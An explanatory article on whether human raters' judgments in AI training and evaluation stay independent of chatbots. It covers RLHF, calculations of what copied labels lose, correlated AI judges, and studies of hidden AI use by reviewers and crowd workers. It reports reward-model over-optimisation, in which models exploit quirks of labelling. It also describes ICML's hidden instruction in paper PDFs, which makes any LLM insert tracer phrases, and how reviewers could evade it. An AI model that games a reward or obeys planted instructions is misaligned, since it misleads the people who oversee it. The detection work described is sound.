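# Independence of human judgment in AI feedback and evaluation

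## What is an independent human judgment, and why is it collected?

A human judgment about an AI model's output is independent, in the loosest sense, when it comes from the person who gives it and not from the model. Companies that build large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) collect these judgments in bulk by paying raters, people who label, compare or score items, to read a model's answers and record which of two is better. These records, called preference labels, help train the next version of the model, and similar judgments help show whether the training worked. Both uses assume that the judgment is the rater's own, but a rater can report a chatbot's judgment instead without the record looking any different.

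Developers turn to people because a model trained only on large collections of text mostly reproduces the patterns in that text, including harmful and biased speech. Nobody has a formula for "helpful" or "a good summary" that a computer could apply, but people can recognise these qualities without one. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so comparisons became the standard unit of human feedback.

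### From one comparison to a trained model

The example throughout is a comparison from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a man of twenty asks what to bring and what to do on his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the woman at a festival, they will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous. Summary A, from one model, mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Summary B, from another model, leaves out how they met but includes the first date, the cycling and the nerves. The rater has to choose the better summary by the researchers' standard, which is how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Suppose she picks B.

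Her choice becomes one line in a dataset, containing the post, the two summaries, and the letter B. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. They used comparisons like these to train a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, or score. Training pushes B's score above A's, and the difference between the scores is the predicted log odds that a human would prefer B. A difference of zero predicts an even split, and a difference of one predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose B. A single label hardly changes the reward model, but training on tens of thousands lets it score summaries of posts no rater has seen.

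The summarising model then writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the summariser to make high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. If raters tended to favour summaries like B, the summariser will start to mention that people are nervous. No human takes part at this stage, but whatever shaped the raters' verdicts, whether good sense, haste or a chatbot, now shapes the summariser through the reward model.

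The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it from summaries to general instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, and used the rankings to train InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a newer family of methods that skip the reward model and adjust the main model directly on the preference data. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds that developers of production systems rarely go through the process only once, and instead keep updating the preference data, the reward models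 and the test questions. In all these variants, the rater's recorded choice enters at the same point, and no later step involves asking the rater what she meant.

Developers collect human judgments a second time to test the trained model. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early reward model, some lightly and some hard, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became "anti-correlated with human preferences". A developer who watched only the scores would have missed this. The new human judgments could reveal it only because they did not come from the reward model.

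Even new judgments may not be independent enough if they come from the same pool of people whose labels trained the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, calls testing a model this way "perilous" because training can reward the model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group from the same vendors, who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested how well the models predicted the preferences of the fifth. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the labelers left out (69.6%) than for those used in training (72.4%). These are sensible precautions against a model that has merely learned the tastes of 40 people,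 but they offer no protection if both groups consult the same chatbot.

Human labels are also used to validate AI judges, usually by measuring how often the judge agrees with people. Many developers now have a language model do the comparing, which is cheap and fast but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, may pass on the judging model's biases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) objects that high agreement is meaningless where people had no real view and simply produced an answer. The same problem arises if the raters copied their verdicts from a similar model, because the agreement rate then partly measures how well AI models agree with each other.

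*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of what a rater's verdict contributes that the literature mixes together. Raters may extend the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or have a kind of authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. InstructGPT fits the first account, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", meaning the researchers'. The case for independence is clearest under the second. If a rater's verdict is evidence, a designer who disagrees with it has a reason to think again, and that reason is weaker if the rater copied the verdict from a chatbot. Copying also does damage under the other two accounts, since a chatbot is neither the designer nor a member of the public. The rater fails to follow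 instructions under the first account, and the verdict lacks the public's authority under the third.

### Three meanings of "independent"

"Independent" can refer to three different properties, and conflating them causes much confusion. A judgment is causally independent of the model if the model's verdict did not influence it. It is statistically independent if the rater's errors are not correlated with the model's. It is evidentially independent if someone who already has the model's verdict can learn more about the truth from it.

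Independent judgments can still be statistically correlated, because good judges agree most of the time. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) uses a jury to explain why. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, it becomes more likely that the defendant is guilty, and therefore more likely that a second competent juror will think so too. Their opinions are correlated even though they haven't spoken to each other. The opinions are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the defendant is guilty, the first juror's opinion doesn't help us predict the second's.

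The same test applies to the summaries, using only the pairs in which B really is better. A chatbot will wrongly pick A on some of these. If the rater picks A no more often on those pairs than on the rest, her errors are independent of the chatbot's. If her errors are concentrated on the pairs the chatbot gets wrong, they are not independent, however well she does overall. Independence is therefore different from disagreement. A rater who agrees with the chatbot on nearly every easy pair may still be completely independent of it. Deliberately contradicting the chatbot does not make a rater independent, because anyone who knows its answer can predict hers.

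All this assumes there is a truth about which summary is better. This is fairly easy to defend for summaries, because a reader can check them against the post. For taste or offence, the truth may be a fact about people, namely what a given community would prefer, and Coyne counts raters as possible evidence about that too.

The three properties often go together, which is why one word has done for all of them. But each can fail without the others.

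Suppose the rater has never used a chatbot. The man in the post says he has had a girlfriend for three years, though without any actual dating. A rater reading hastily could think that a long relationship has just ended, and might then choose a summary that says so. A language model could misread the same sentence. Both would then be wrong because of the same confusing words, even though neither influenced the other. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a tempting mistake to infer statistical independence from causal independence, and lists shared evidence, shared language and shared concepts among the common causes that make people's votes correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of sunny weather that puts every juror in a lenient mood. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they very likely share some of their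 raters' reading habits.

Unaided judgments, those a rater forms without any AI's opinion on the item, will therefore seldom be conditionally independent of the model in the strict sense. Dietrich and Spiekermann propose holding fixed every common cause, including the confusing sentence, along with the truth. This restores independence in theory. But according to the encyclopedia entry, on items where the shared evidence misleads, each judge may be wrong more often than right, and a larger group then only makes a wrong majority more likely. The defensible claim is that an unaided rater shares only some of the model's errors, while a rater who copies the model repeats all of its errors on the items she copies.

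Influence can also occur without shared errors. Suppose the rater asks a chatbot about the two summaries, and it favours A. She finds this odd, so she rereads the post more slowly and chooses B. Her judgment is not causally independent, because the chatbot changed what she did, but she did not repeat its error. Experiments can measure how often people react this way and how often they just accept the chatbot's answer.

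The last case is a rater who tosses a coin. The model has no influence on the coin, and the coin's errors do not follow the model's, so the rating is both causally and statistically independent. It is still worthless, because it has no connection with the truth. A useful judgment needs that connection as well as independence, and using a human rater does not guarantee it. Choice blindness is people's tendency not to notice when a choice attributed to them is not the one they made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reported experiments on this tendency and found that annotators do not detect swapped preferences. Human preferences can therefore be weak evidence even when no AI has influenced them.

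The evidential sense of independence is the one that matters to a developer, and it comes in degrees. Twenty witnesses who tell the same story are more convincing than one, as Dietrich and Spiekermann note, but if most of a group blindly follow a single opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. If twenty raters all paste the pair into the same chatbot, their judgments provide little more evidence than the chatbot's answer, which the developer could have gotten directly. A rater who copies only occasionally still adds some evidence, and the next section calculates how much.

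A rater has to read what models write, since the two summaries are what she is judging, but she must reach her verdict without a model's advice. This doesn't remove all of the model's influence, because a fluent, confident answer can win a reader over by its manner alone. Still, being taken in by summary A is different from being told by a chatbot that A is better. In the first case a human reader has at least reacted to the text, and the developer wanted to know her reaction, mistaken or not.

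### Hidden and sanctioned assistance

Hidden assistance is raters' use of AI without the knowledge of the people who collect the labels. Sanctioned assistance is AI help that the collector provides or permits, and records. Such help is an ordinary part of some projects. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from preference data that humans and AI curated together, the guideline for human annotators included sentences on using LLMs and web search. The definition requires a record as well as permission because a collector who allows chatbots but does not record which labels they were used for is not much better placed than one who forbids them and is disobeyed.

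The same click can belong to either kind. Say the rater pastes the beach post and both summaries into a chatbot, reads that B is better, and chooses B. If the collector's own interface offered that opinion and logged it, the collector has a record of how the label came about. If she did it in a private window, the collector receives only the letter. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) models this problem. A rater's answer can come from a "high-effort signal", which takes careful thought, or a "cheap signal", such as an LLM's reply, and the two are related only through the truth about the item. The collector sees the rater's report but neither signal. A choice between A and B also lacks the stylistic clues that might reveal an essay's origin.

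Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, identify two problems with undisclosed chatbot use. The data are no longer the human standard they were meant to be, and the buyer could have prompted the model directly, probably for less money. Their study of paid online workers was an early sign that such use happens in practice. Both problems remain even when the chatbot is right. A copied verdict may well be correct, perhaps more often than the rater's own would have been, and the most serious dispute about the subject is whether that makes up for these problems.

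The thesis has two parts. The first is that human labels are valuable as evidence because they come from outside the model, so they lose value as raters' verdicts come to depend on the model's, even if each label looks as good as before. The second is that a collector who records which raters had AI help, and on which items, can compare labels made with and without help and estimate how much outside evidence has been lost. If the help is hidden, the collector can't make that comparison. Either part can be true without the other. Someone who thinks only accuracy matters will reject the first but may still want the records, because without them nobody can tell whether the help made the labels more accurate.

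## How much does a label tell us once it partly copies the model?

When a rater copies only some of her verdicts from a chatbot, the data still contain her own judgments, mixed with the copies. Basic probability is enough to work out how much information the mixed labels carry. Copying can make the labels both more accurate and less informative, which is a problem for anyone who checks raters by their accuracy.

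### A worked example

Suppose again that a rater is comparing the two summaries of the beach-date post, and that A and B are equally likely to be better. The developer already has the verdict of a model that is right about such pairs 80% of the time. The rater, working alone, is right 70% of the time. Given which summary is better, their errors are independent, so she does just as well on the pairs the model gets wrong as on the others. Real raters and models share some errors, so this assumption makes her unaided label look more informative than it would be, but it isolates the effect of copying.

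We can combine verdicts using likelihood ratios, where each ratio is the probability of a verdict if B is better divided by its probability if A is better. The model picks B on 80% of the pairs where B is better and on 20% of the pairs where A is better, so its choice of B has a ratio of 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of B, a probability of 80%. The rater's unaided choice of B has a ratio of 70/30, or about 2.33. Because the rater's and model's errors are independent, we can multiply their ratios. When both choose B, the odds rise to about 9.3 to 1, a probability of about 90%.

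Now suppose the rater copies the model's verdict on a randomly chosen share c of the pairs and judges the rest herself. The developer knows c but can't tell which labels are copies. When the model is right, her label matches its verdict if she copies it or judges correctly herself, which has probability c + 0.7(1 − c). When the model is wrong, her label matches if she copies it or makes the same mistake herself, which has probability c + 0.3(1 − c). At c = 0.5 these probabilities are 85% and 65%, so her agreement is only 85/65, or 1.31, times as likely when the model is right as when it is wrong. It raises the odds from 4 to 5.2, which means the shared verdict is right 84% of the time. At c = 1 her label always matches the model's, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at the 80% it was before she gave her label.

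Unlike agreement, disagreement is equally strong evidence at every copying rate below 1. The rater can contradict the model only on pairs where she did not copy, so the chance of a contradiction is 0.3(1 − c) if the model is right and 0.7(1 − c) if it is wrong. The factor (1 − c) cancels in the ratio, leaving 3/7. A contradiction therefore lowers the probability that the model is right from 80% to 63%, however often she copies. But copying makes contradictions less frequent. She contradicts the model on 38% of pairs at c = 0 and on 19% at c = 0.5, so a developer who relies on contradictions to find the model's mistakes loses half of them.

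| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Label agrees with the model | 62% | 81% | 100% |
| Model is right, given that the label agrees | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| Model is right, given that the label disagrees | 63% | 63% | no such cases |
| Information the label adds to the model's verdict | 0.077 bits | 0.027 bits | 0 bits |

The label's accuracy rises because she replaces some of her own verdicts, which are right 70% of the time, with verdicts that are right 80% of the time, but the values in the bottom row fall.

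### Why accuracy and information come apart

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit is the amount that settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Taken alone, a label that is right 70% of the time provides 0.12 bits about which summary is better. This rises to 0.19 bits at 75% and 0.28 bits at 80%, so copying improves the label by this measure.

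But the developer already has the model's verdict, so the relevant measure is conditional information, which is how much the label reduces his remaining uncertainty about the truth. A verdict that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. If an unaided label agrees with it, 0.459 bits remain. If the label disagrees, the uncertainty rises to 0.949 bits, because he now has good reason to doubt the model. The two agree on 62% of pairs and disagree on 38%, so an average of 0.645 bits remains, a reduction of 0.077 bits. The same calculation gives a reduction of 0.027 bits at c = 0.5 and none at c = 1.

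Copying half the labels therefore removes about two thirds of the information they add. Half is lost because the copies contribute nothing. The rest is lost because the developer can't tell the copies from the real judgments, and so has to discount every label that agrees with the model. If the rater flagged each copy, the developer could set those labels aside and keep the full 0.077 bits from each of the others, an average of 0.038 bits over all the labels. Without the flags, the average falls to 0.027 bits, a further loss of about 30%.

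The data processing inequality explains why the model's greater accuracy doesn't help. It states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about its source. If the rater always copies the model, the truth can affect her label only through the model's verdict, so her label adds nothing to that verdict. If she copies at random, then for anyone who knows the model's verdict, her label is her own judgment with some answers overwritten, and overwriting answers at random can't add information, however accurate the replacements are.

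The assumption that the rater copies at random matters a great deal. Suppose her 70% accuracy comes from knowing the answer on 40% of pairs and tossing a coin on the other 60%. If she copies the model only where she would have tossed the coin, her labels become 88% accurate, and whenever she contradicts the model, the model is wrong. The conditional information rises from 0.077 to 0.21 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, because she also knows when she is guessing, and her labels reflect some of that knowledge when she copies selectively. If she instead copied a random 60% of pairs, the figure would fall to 0.02 bits. So the copying rate alone does not determine how much information is lost. A rater who asks a chatbot only when she is stumped may do no harm, while one who asks whenever a post is long may be discarding judgments she could have made well.

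### The same copying in an evaluation

Copying also inflates the agreement rate that developers use to validate an AI judge. If the judge agrees with unaided labels at rate a and raters copy its verdicts at rate c, the measured agreement is c + (1 − c)a, because copied labels always match the judge and the others match it at rate a. This is c(1 − a) higher than the agreement with unaided labels.

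In the worked example, the model and the unaided rater agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.7) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.3), so a is 62%. At c = 0.5 the measured agreement rises to 81%, although the model has not changed. A developer who planned to replace his raters with the model once agreement reached 80% would now do so, based on evidence that came partly from the model.

Copying can also make the less accurate of two AI judges score higher. A second judge that is right 85% of the time, with errors independent of everyone else's, would agree with 64% of unaided labels, compared with 62% for the first model. If the raters copied half their labels from the first model, the first model would agree with 81% of the labels and the second judge with 67.5%.

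A similar distortion appears in real data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) took multiple-choice questions with known answers, but marked models against another model's answers instead. Each judge model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Human labels copied entirely from one chatbot would distort accuracy scores in the same way.

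### Many raters, few votes

Developers often collect several labels for each item, hoping the errors will cancel. This works well with unaided raters. If nine raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time.

If each of the nine raters copies the same model on half the pairs, chosen separately for each rater, every rater's accuracy rises to 75%, but the majority's falls to 83%. When the model is right, 85% of labels are right and the majority is almost always right. When the model is wrong, only 35% of labels are right and the majority is usually wrong too. Adding raters lowers the majority's accuracy further, because the majority of a larger group matches the model more reliably, including when the model is wrong. In a very large group, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as the model.

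This can happen even when copiers are a minority. When the model gets a pair wrong, the wrong answer receives a share c + 0.3(1 − c) of the labels, from the copiers and the 30% of honest raters who make a mistake. That share exceeds one half once c is above 2/7, or about 29%. A large enough group will outvote the model's errors only if c is below this threshold.

Statisticians summarise this kind of loss as an effective number of votes, meaning the number of fully independent judgments that would be worth as much as a given set of correlated ones. If n judgments have uncorrelated errors, averaging them divides the variance of the error by n. If each pair of errors has an average correlation of r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors, averaging divides the variance only by

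n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

and this is the effective number. It equals n when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. As n grows it approaches a ceiling of 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.25 even a million judgments are worth no more than four.

Two raters who copy the same model half the time share the model's errors only on the quarter of pairs where both copy. This gives their errors a correlation of 0.21. Nine such raters are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above 4.7. If they copy a quarter of the time, the correlation drops to 0.05 and the ceiling rises to about 20. The correlation grows roughly with the square of the copying rate, so copying does a group little harm unless it is frequent.

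These counts apply to a simple average or majority vote. A developer who has the model's own verdicts and knows the copying rate c can do better. At c = 0.5, about 85% of a large group will agree with the model where it is right and about 65% where it is wrong, so with enough raters the developer can tell which is the case. This doesn't work when the copying is hidden, because the developer then doesn't know c.

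*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of sources with correlated estimation errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) restates this result as the formula above and lists correlations from earlier studies of human experts. Thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine, forecasting its yearly page sales from the same five facts, had an average correlation of 0.60. Correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts and 0.84 to 0.97 among sports forecasters. These are correlations between forecasts, so they partly reflect shared skill as well as shared mistakes. Measuring how much information a group loses requires the correlation between its members' errors.

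### How correlated are AI judges?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that correlation for nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models mainly judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human labels that earlier researchers had collected for each item. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.56.

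The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. To measure how much accuracy the panel lost because its judges' errors were correlated, Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns who erred independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if they had erred independently. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

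Some of this correlation could arise because everyone tends to get hard items wrong. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar extent, which keeps the effect of difficulty for people and removes any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so most of it has some other source. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one, apart from one method that helped on some tasks and hurt on another.

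Kohli also ran the judges on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, as a preference rater does. The panel was worth only 1.99 independent votes on this test, but its accuracy was much higher, at 92.7%. Judges with low independence can therefore still be accurate, though when they are wrong, they mostly make the same mistakes.

Treating the majority view of 100 people as the truth works poorly on ambiguous items, where a judge can be marked "wrong" for agreeing with 45 of them. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) address this problem directly. They tested 32 models from ten companies, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on items from the same three collections of language-inference questions that Kohli had used. Measured as before, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, barely more than Kohli's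 judges, even though there were more than three times as many and most were newer.

Li and colleagues then compared the models with the full spread of human answers. If 60 people choose one label, 30 a second and 10 a third, a judge who picks the second is closer to human opinion than one who picks the third, but right-or-wrong scoring marks both wrong. So the researchers worked out how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the spread of human answers as closely as the 32 models did. It took 2.3 people on one collection, 3.8 on another and 3.4 on the last. Adding more models of the same kind would raise these figures to no more than 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. In a separate check, a slightly different set of 32 models judged whether online comments were toxic, and matched the human spread as closely as 1.5 people would.

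Li and colleagues also report a higher figure, 4.2 to 6.5 people, for the language tasks. It measures how varied the models' departures from human opinion are, but not whether those departures cancel out. A developer who wants to know what people think needs the lower figure, since a varied panel can still be wrong on average. They add that neither figure is a general rate at which models can replace people.

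Kohli estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice the figure for the models. But Kohli built each human panel by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled answers of the 100 annotators, without following any individual from one item to the next. The data therefore would not reveal a correlation between two raters who share a habit, such as reading hastily. As a result, the estimate may overstate how independent human raters are, and it can't show what happens when some of them use a chatbot.

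Other panels of AI judges give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges built on openly available models were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labels for e-commerce data, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6. That panel still outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's barely matched its best member or did worse. A panel with a low effective number can therefore still be useful, but 21 matching verdicts amount to fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence.

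### Does it help to ask a different company's chatbot?

A rater labelling data for one company's model might consult a rival's chatbot and consider her label independent of the model she is helping to train. Kohli's results give little support for this. Pairs of judges from the same company had error correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. Li and colleagues compared random panels of nine judges with panels that had at most one judge per company. On their more generous measure, the mixed panels were worth about 0.1 of a person more than the random ones on two tasks and no more on the third.

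The company matters more in some settings. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a gap of 0.19 on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, although its ten judges were still worth only 3.36 votes there. Changing companies reduces the shared errors by an amount that depends on the task, but it doesn't come close to removing them in any of these studies.

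Choosing the best chatbot she can find doesn't help a rater either. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for whether the same company made them. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In a related result, Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones made small panels more varied and slightly more accurate, though they chose and tested these panels on the same items.

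Even so, a label copied from a different chatbot can be informative. On Kohli's preference task, the average correlation was 0.44. Suppose the rater in the worked example copies every label from an outside chatbot that is also right 80% of the time and has this correlation with the developer's model. When the chatbot and the model agree, they are right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for the model and an unaided rater. The copied label adds 0.075 bits to the model's verdict, almost the same as the 0.077 bits the rater's own label would have added, because the chatbot's higher accuracy makes up for the errors it shares with the model. With a correlation of 0.60, as between Claude and Gemini, the copied label would add only 0.049 bits.

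So the developer may lose little information when only one rater copies a rival's chatbot. But a second rater who copies the same chatbot adds nothing, so the developer loses the 0.068 bits that a second unaided rater would have added to what the model and the first rater provided.

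## How often do raters use AI without saying so?

The size of this loss in practice depends on how often raters copy. The best measurements are of people doing similar jobs, such as reviewing research papers or summarising medical abstracts. Professional chatbot raters have mostly described their habits to journalists, anonymously and without figures.

### Reviewers who had agreed not to

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading AI research conference, asks researchers to review each other's submissions. Like raters, reviewers read and judge someone else's work, though they are experts and volunteers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, December 2025) announced the two policies that the conference offered reviewers for 2026. Policy A banned LLMs entirely. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper, search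 for related work and polish their own text, but not to ask for the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers if they were willing to review under it themselves.

The organisers had first surveyed past reviewers. Of the 74 who answered the second of two surveys, about 40% strongly preferred a ban (Policy A) and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule (Policy B). The organisers also asked what would happen if people who preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, and concluded that violations would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". They assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said either policy would do.

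Then they checked whether these reviewers kept their word. They hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in its answer would submit both phrases without knowing it. A person inspected every match, in case the reviewer had spotted the hidden text and mentioned it.

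Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 Policy A reviewers had submitted 795 such reviews. ICML requires each submission to nominate one of its authors as a "reciprocal" reviewer, and 398 of the 506 held that role. The conference rejected the 497 papers that had nominated those 398, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and expelled 51 people who had used an LLM in more than half of theirs. The other 108 reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, although the first version of the post described all 506 that way. The organisers corrected this on 26 March 2026, but older copies still contain the error.

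The organisers put the probability of even one false flag among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001, but they probably missed many cases. The trick was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer could remove the instruction or reword the chatbot's answer. Models also didn't always follow the instruction, though most did so over 80% of the time in the organisers' trials. Agarwal and colleagues concede that they may have caught only the most careless users. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews written under Policy B, so the rate among people who had agreed to the ban must be higher.

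A match proves that an LLM processed the paper and that some of the LLM's text ended up in the review, but not that the LLM decided whether the paper was good. Some reviewers may have broken the rule by having the chatbot write up a judgment they had reached themselves.

### Crowd workers paid to write summaries

Estimates for paid online workers are much higher. Veselovsky and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, made one around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. They hired 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to condense abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into about 100 words, at a dollar per summary. They chose the task partly because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so it probably attracts more AI use than most tasks.

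Off-the-shelf detectors worked badly on these texts. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. So the team trained its own classifier on the original abstracts, 128 summaries that people had written for a study published in 2019, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. It classified 99% of test summaries correctly. Of the 46 new summaries, it rated 21 as more likely than not to be AI-written, including 15 that it rated as at least 98% likely. The widely quoted range of 33 to 46% comes from these counts. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 20% to 45% for the lower figure and from 31% to 61% for the higher one.

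The researchers also logged every keystroke, so they could check the classifier. Workers had typed five of the summaries entirely by hand, and the classifier labelled all five as human, but five cases are too few to rule out frequent false alarms. Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, because many workers pasted passages from the abstract. But in 13 of the pasted summaries, the longest passage shared with the abstract was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, and the classifier flagged ten of these as AI-generated. The pasted text must have come from somewhere else, most likely a chatbot.

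The group's next paper, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, describes two experiments from July 2023 on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. In the first, 161 workers did the same task with no instructions about AI. Estimates of the share who used a language model ranged from 33% to 35%, depending on how the researchers turned the classifier's probabilities into a count.

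The second experiment tested whether data collectors can prevent workers from using AI. The researchers randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups, combining three kinds of request with three copying conditions. Some workers received no request, some an indirect appeal to use their own words, and some a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. Some could copy the abstract freely, some saw it only as an image, and some could not copy or paste. The researchers then asked all the workers whether they had used ChatGPT. The preprint (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) lists the results for all nine groups, and seven of them show the pattern.

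| Condition | AI use estimated by the classifier | Workers who admitted AI use |
|---|---|---|
| No request, no hurdle | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Abstract shown as an image | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| Copy and paste disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| Direct request and image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct request, copy and paste disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

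A direct request combined with a hurdle reduced estimated use by about two fifths. The indirect appeal had no measurable effect. The direct request alone seems to have affected admissions more than actual use, since estimated use fell by less than four percentage points while admissions fell by almost thirteen. These figures are rough because each group had only about 80 workers, and admissions were higher again where the researchers had also disabled pasting. Still, the pattern fits their warning that strict rules may make people less willing to admit using AI. Thirty-one workers showed near-certain signs of AI use, such as impossibly fast work or stray text from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it. Anyone collecting ratings who forbids AI and then asks raters whether they complied will probably underestimate its use.

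Forbidding AI also lowered the quality of the summaries. The researchers measured quality by the share of an abstract's essential keywords that the summary kept, a measure that had closely matched human ratings in earlier work. Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the keywords, and those it labelled as human kept 31%. Directly asking workers not to use AI lowered keyword retention by 5.8%. The result was similar among summaries labelled as human, so the loss of good AI summaries does not fully explain the drop. The researchers suspect that workers became wary of copying phrases from the abstract, even though that is a good way to summarise it.

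The AI-written summaries were also more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of homogeneity, against 27% for the human ones. The 2019 study collected summaries to examine how people lose information when they summarise. A ChatGPT summary is useless for that purpose, even if a buyer who only wanted good summaries might have preferred it.

### Later estimates, from under 1% to more than half

Chatbots have improved greatly since the summer of 2023, and many more people use them, so the EPFL figures are now mainly of historical interest. More recent estimates vary widely, largely because different detectors give different results.

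Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, examined written answers from four surveys conducted in 2021 and three conducted between 2023 and 2024. They asked several LLMs to identify AI-written answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 6% of the older answers and 31% of the newer ones. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so the 6% can serve as an estimate of the false alarm rate, and the increase looks meaningful. But the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged over 40% of the 2021 answers and more than half of the later ones. A second method compared each answer with LLM-generated answers to the same question. At its strictest setting, it flagged about 2% of the newer answers and almost none of the older ones.

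Two of the older surveys recruited people through Reddit and Craigslist, while the newer ones all used Mechanical Turk or Prolific, so some of the increase could reflect who was answering. The study supports the claim that AI use in surveys rose after 2022, but it can't establish whether the true share is nearer to 2% or 30%.

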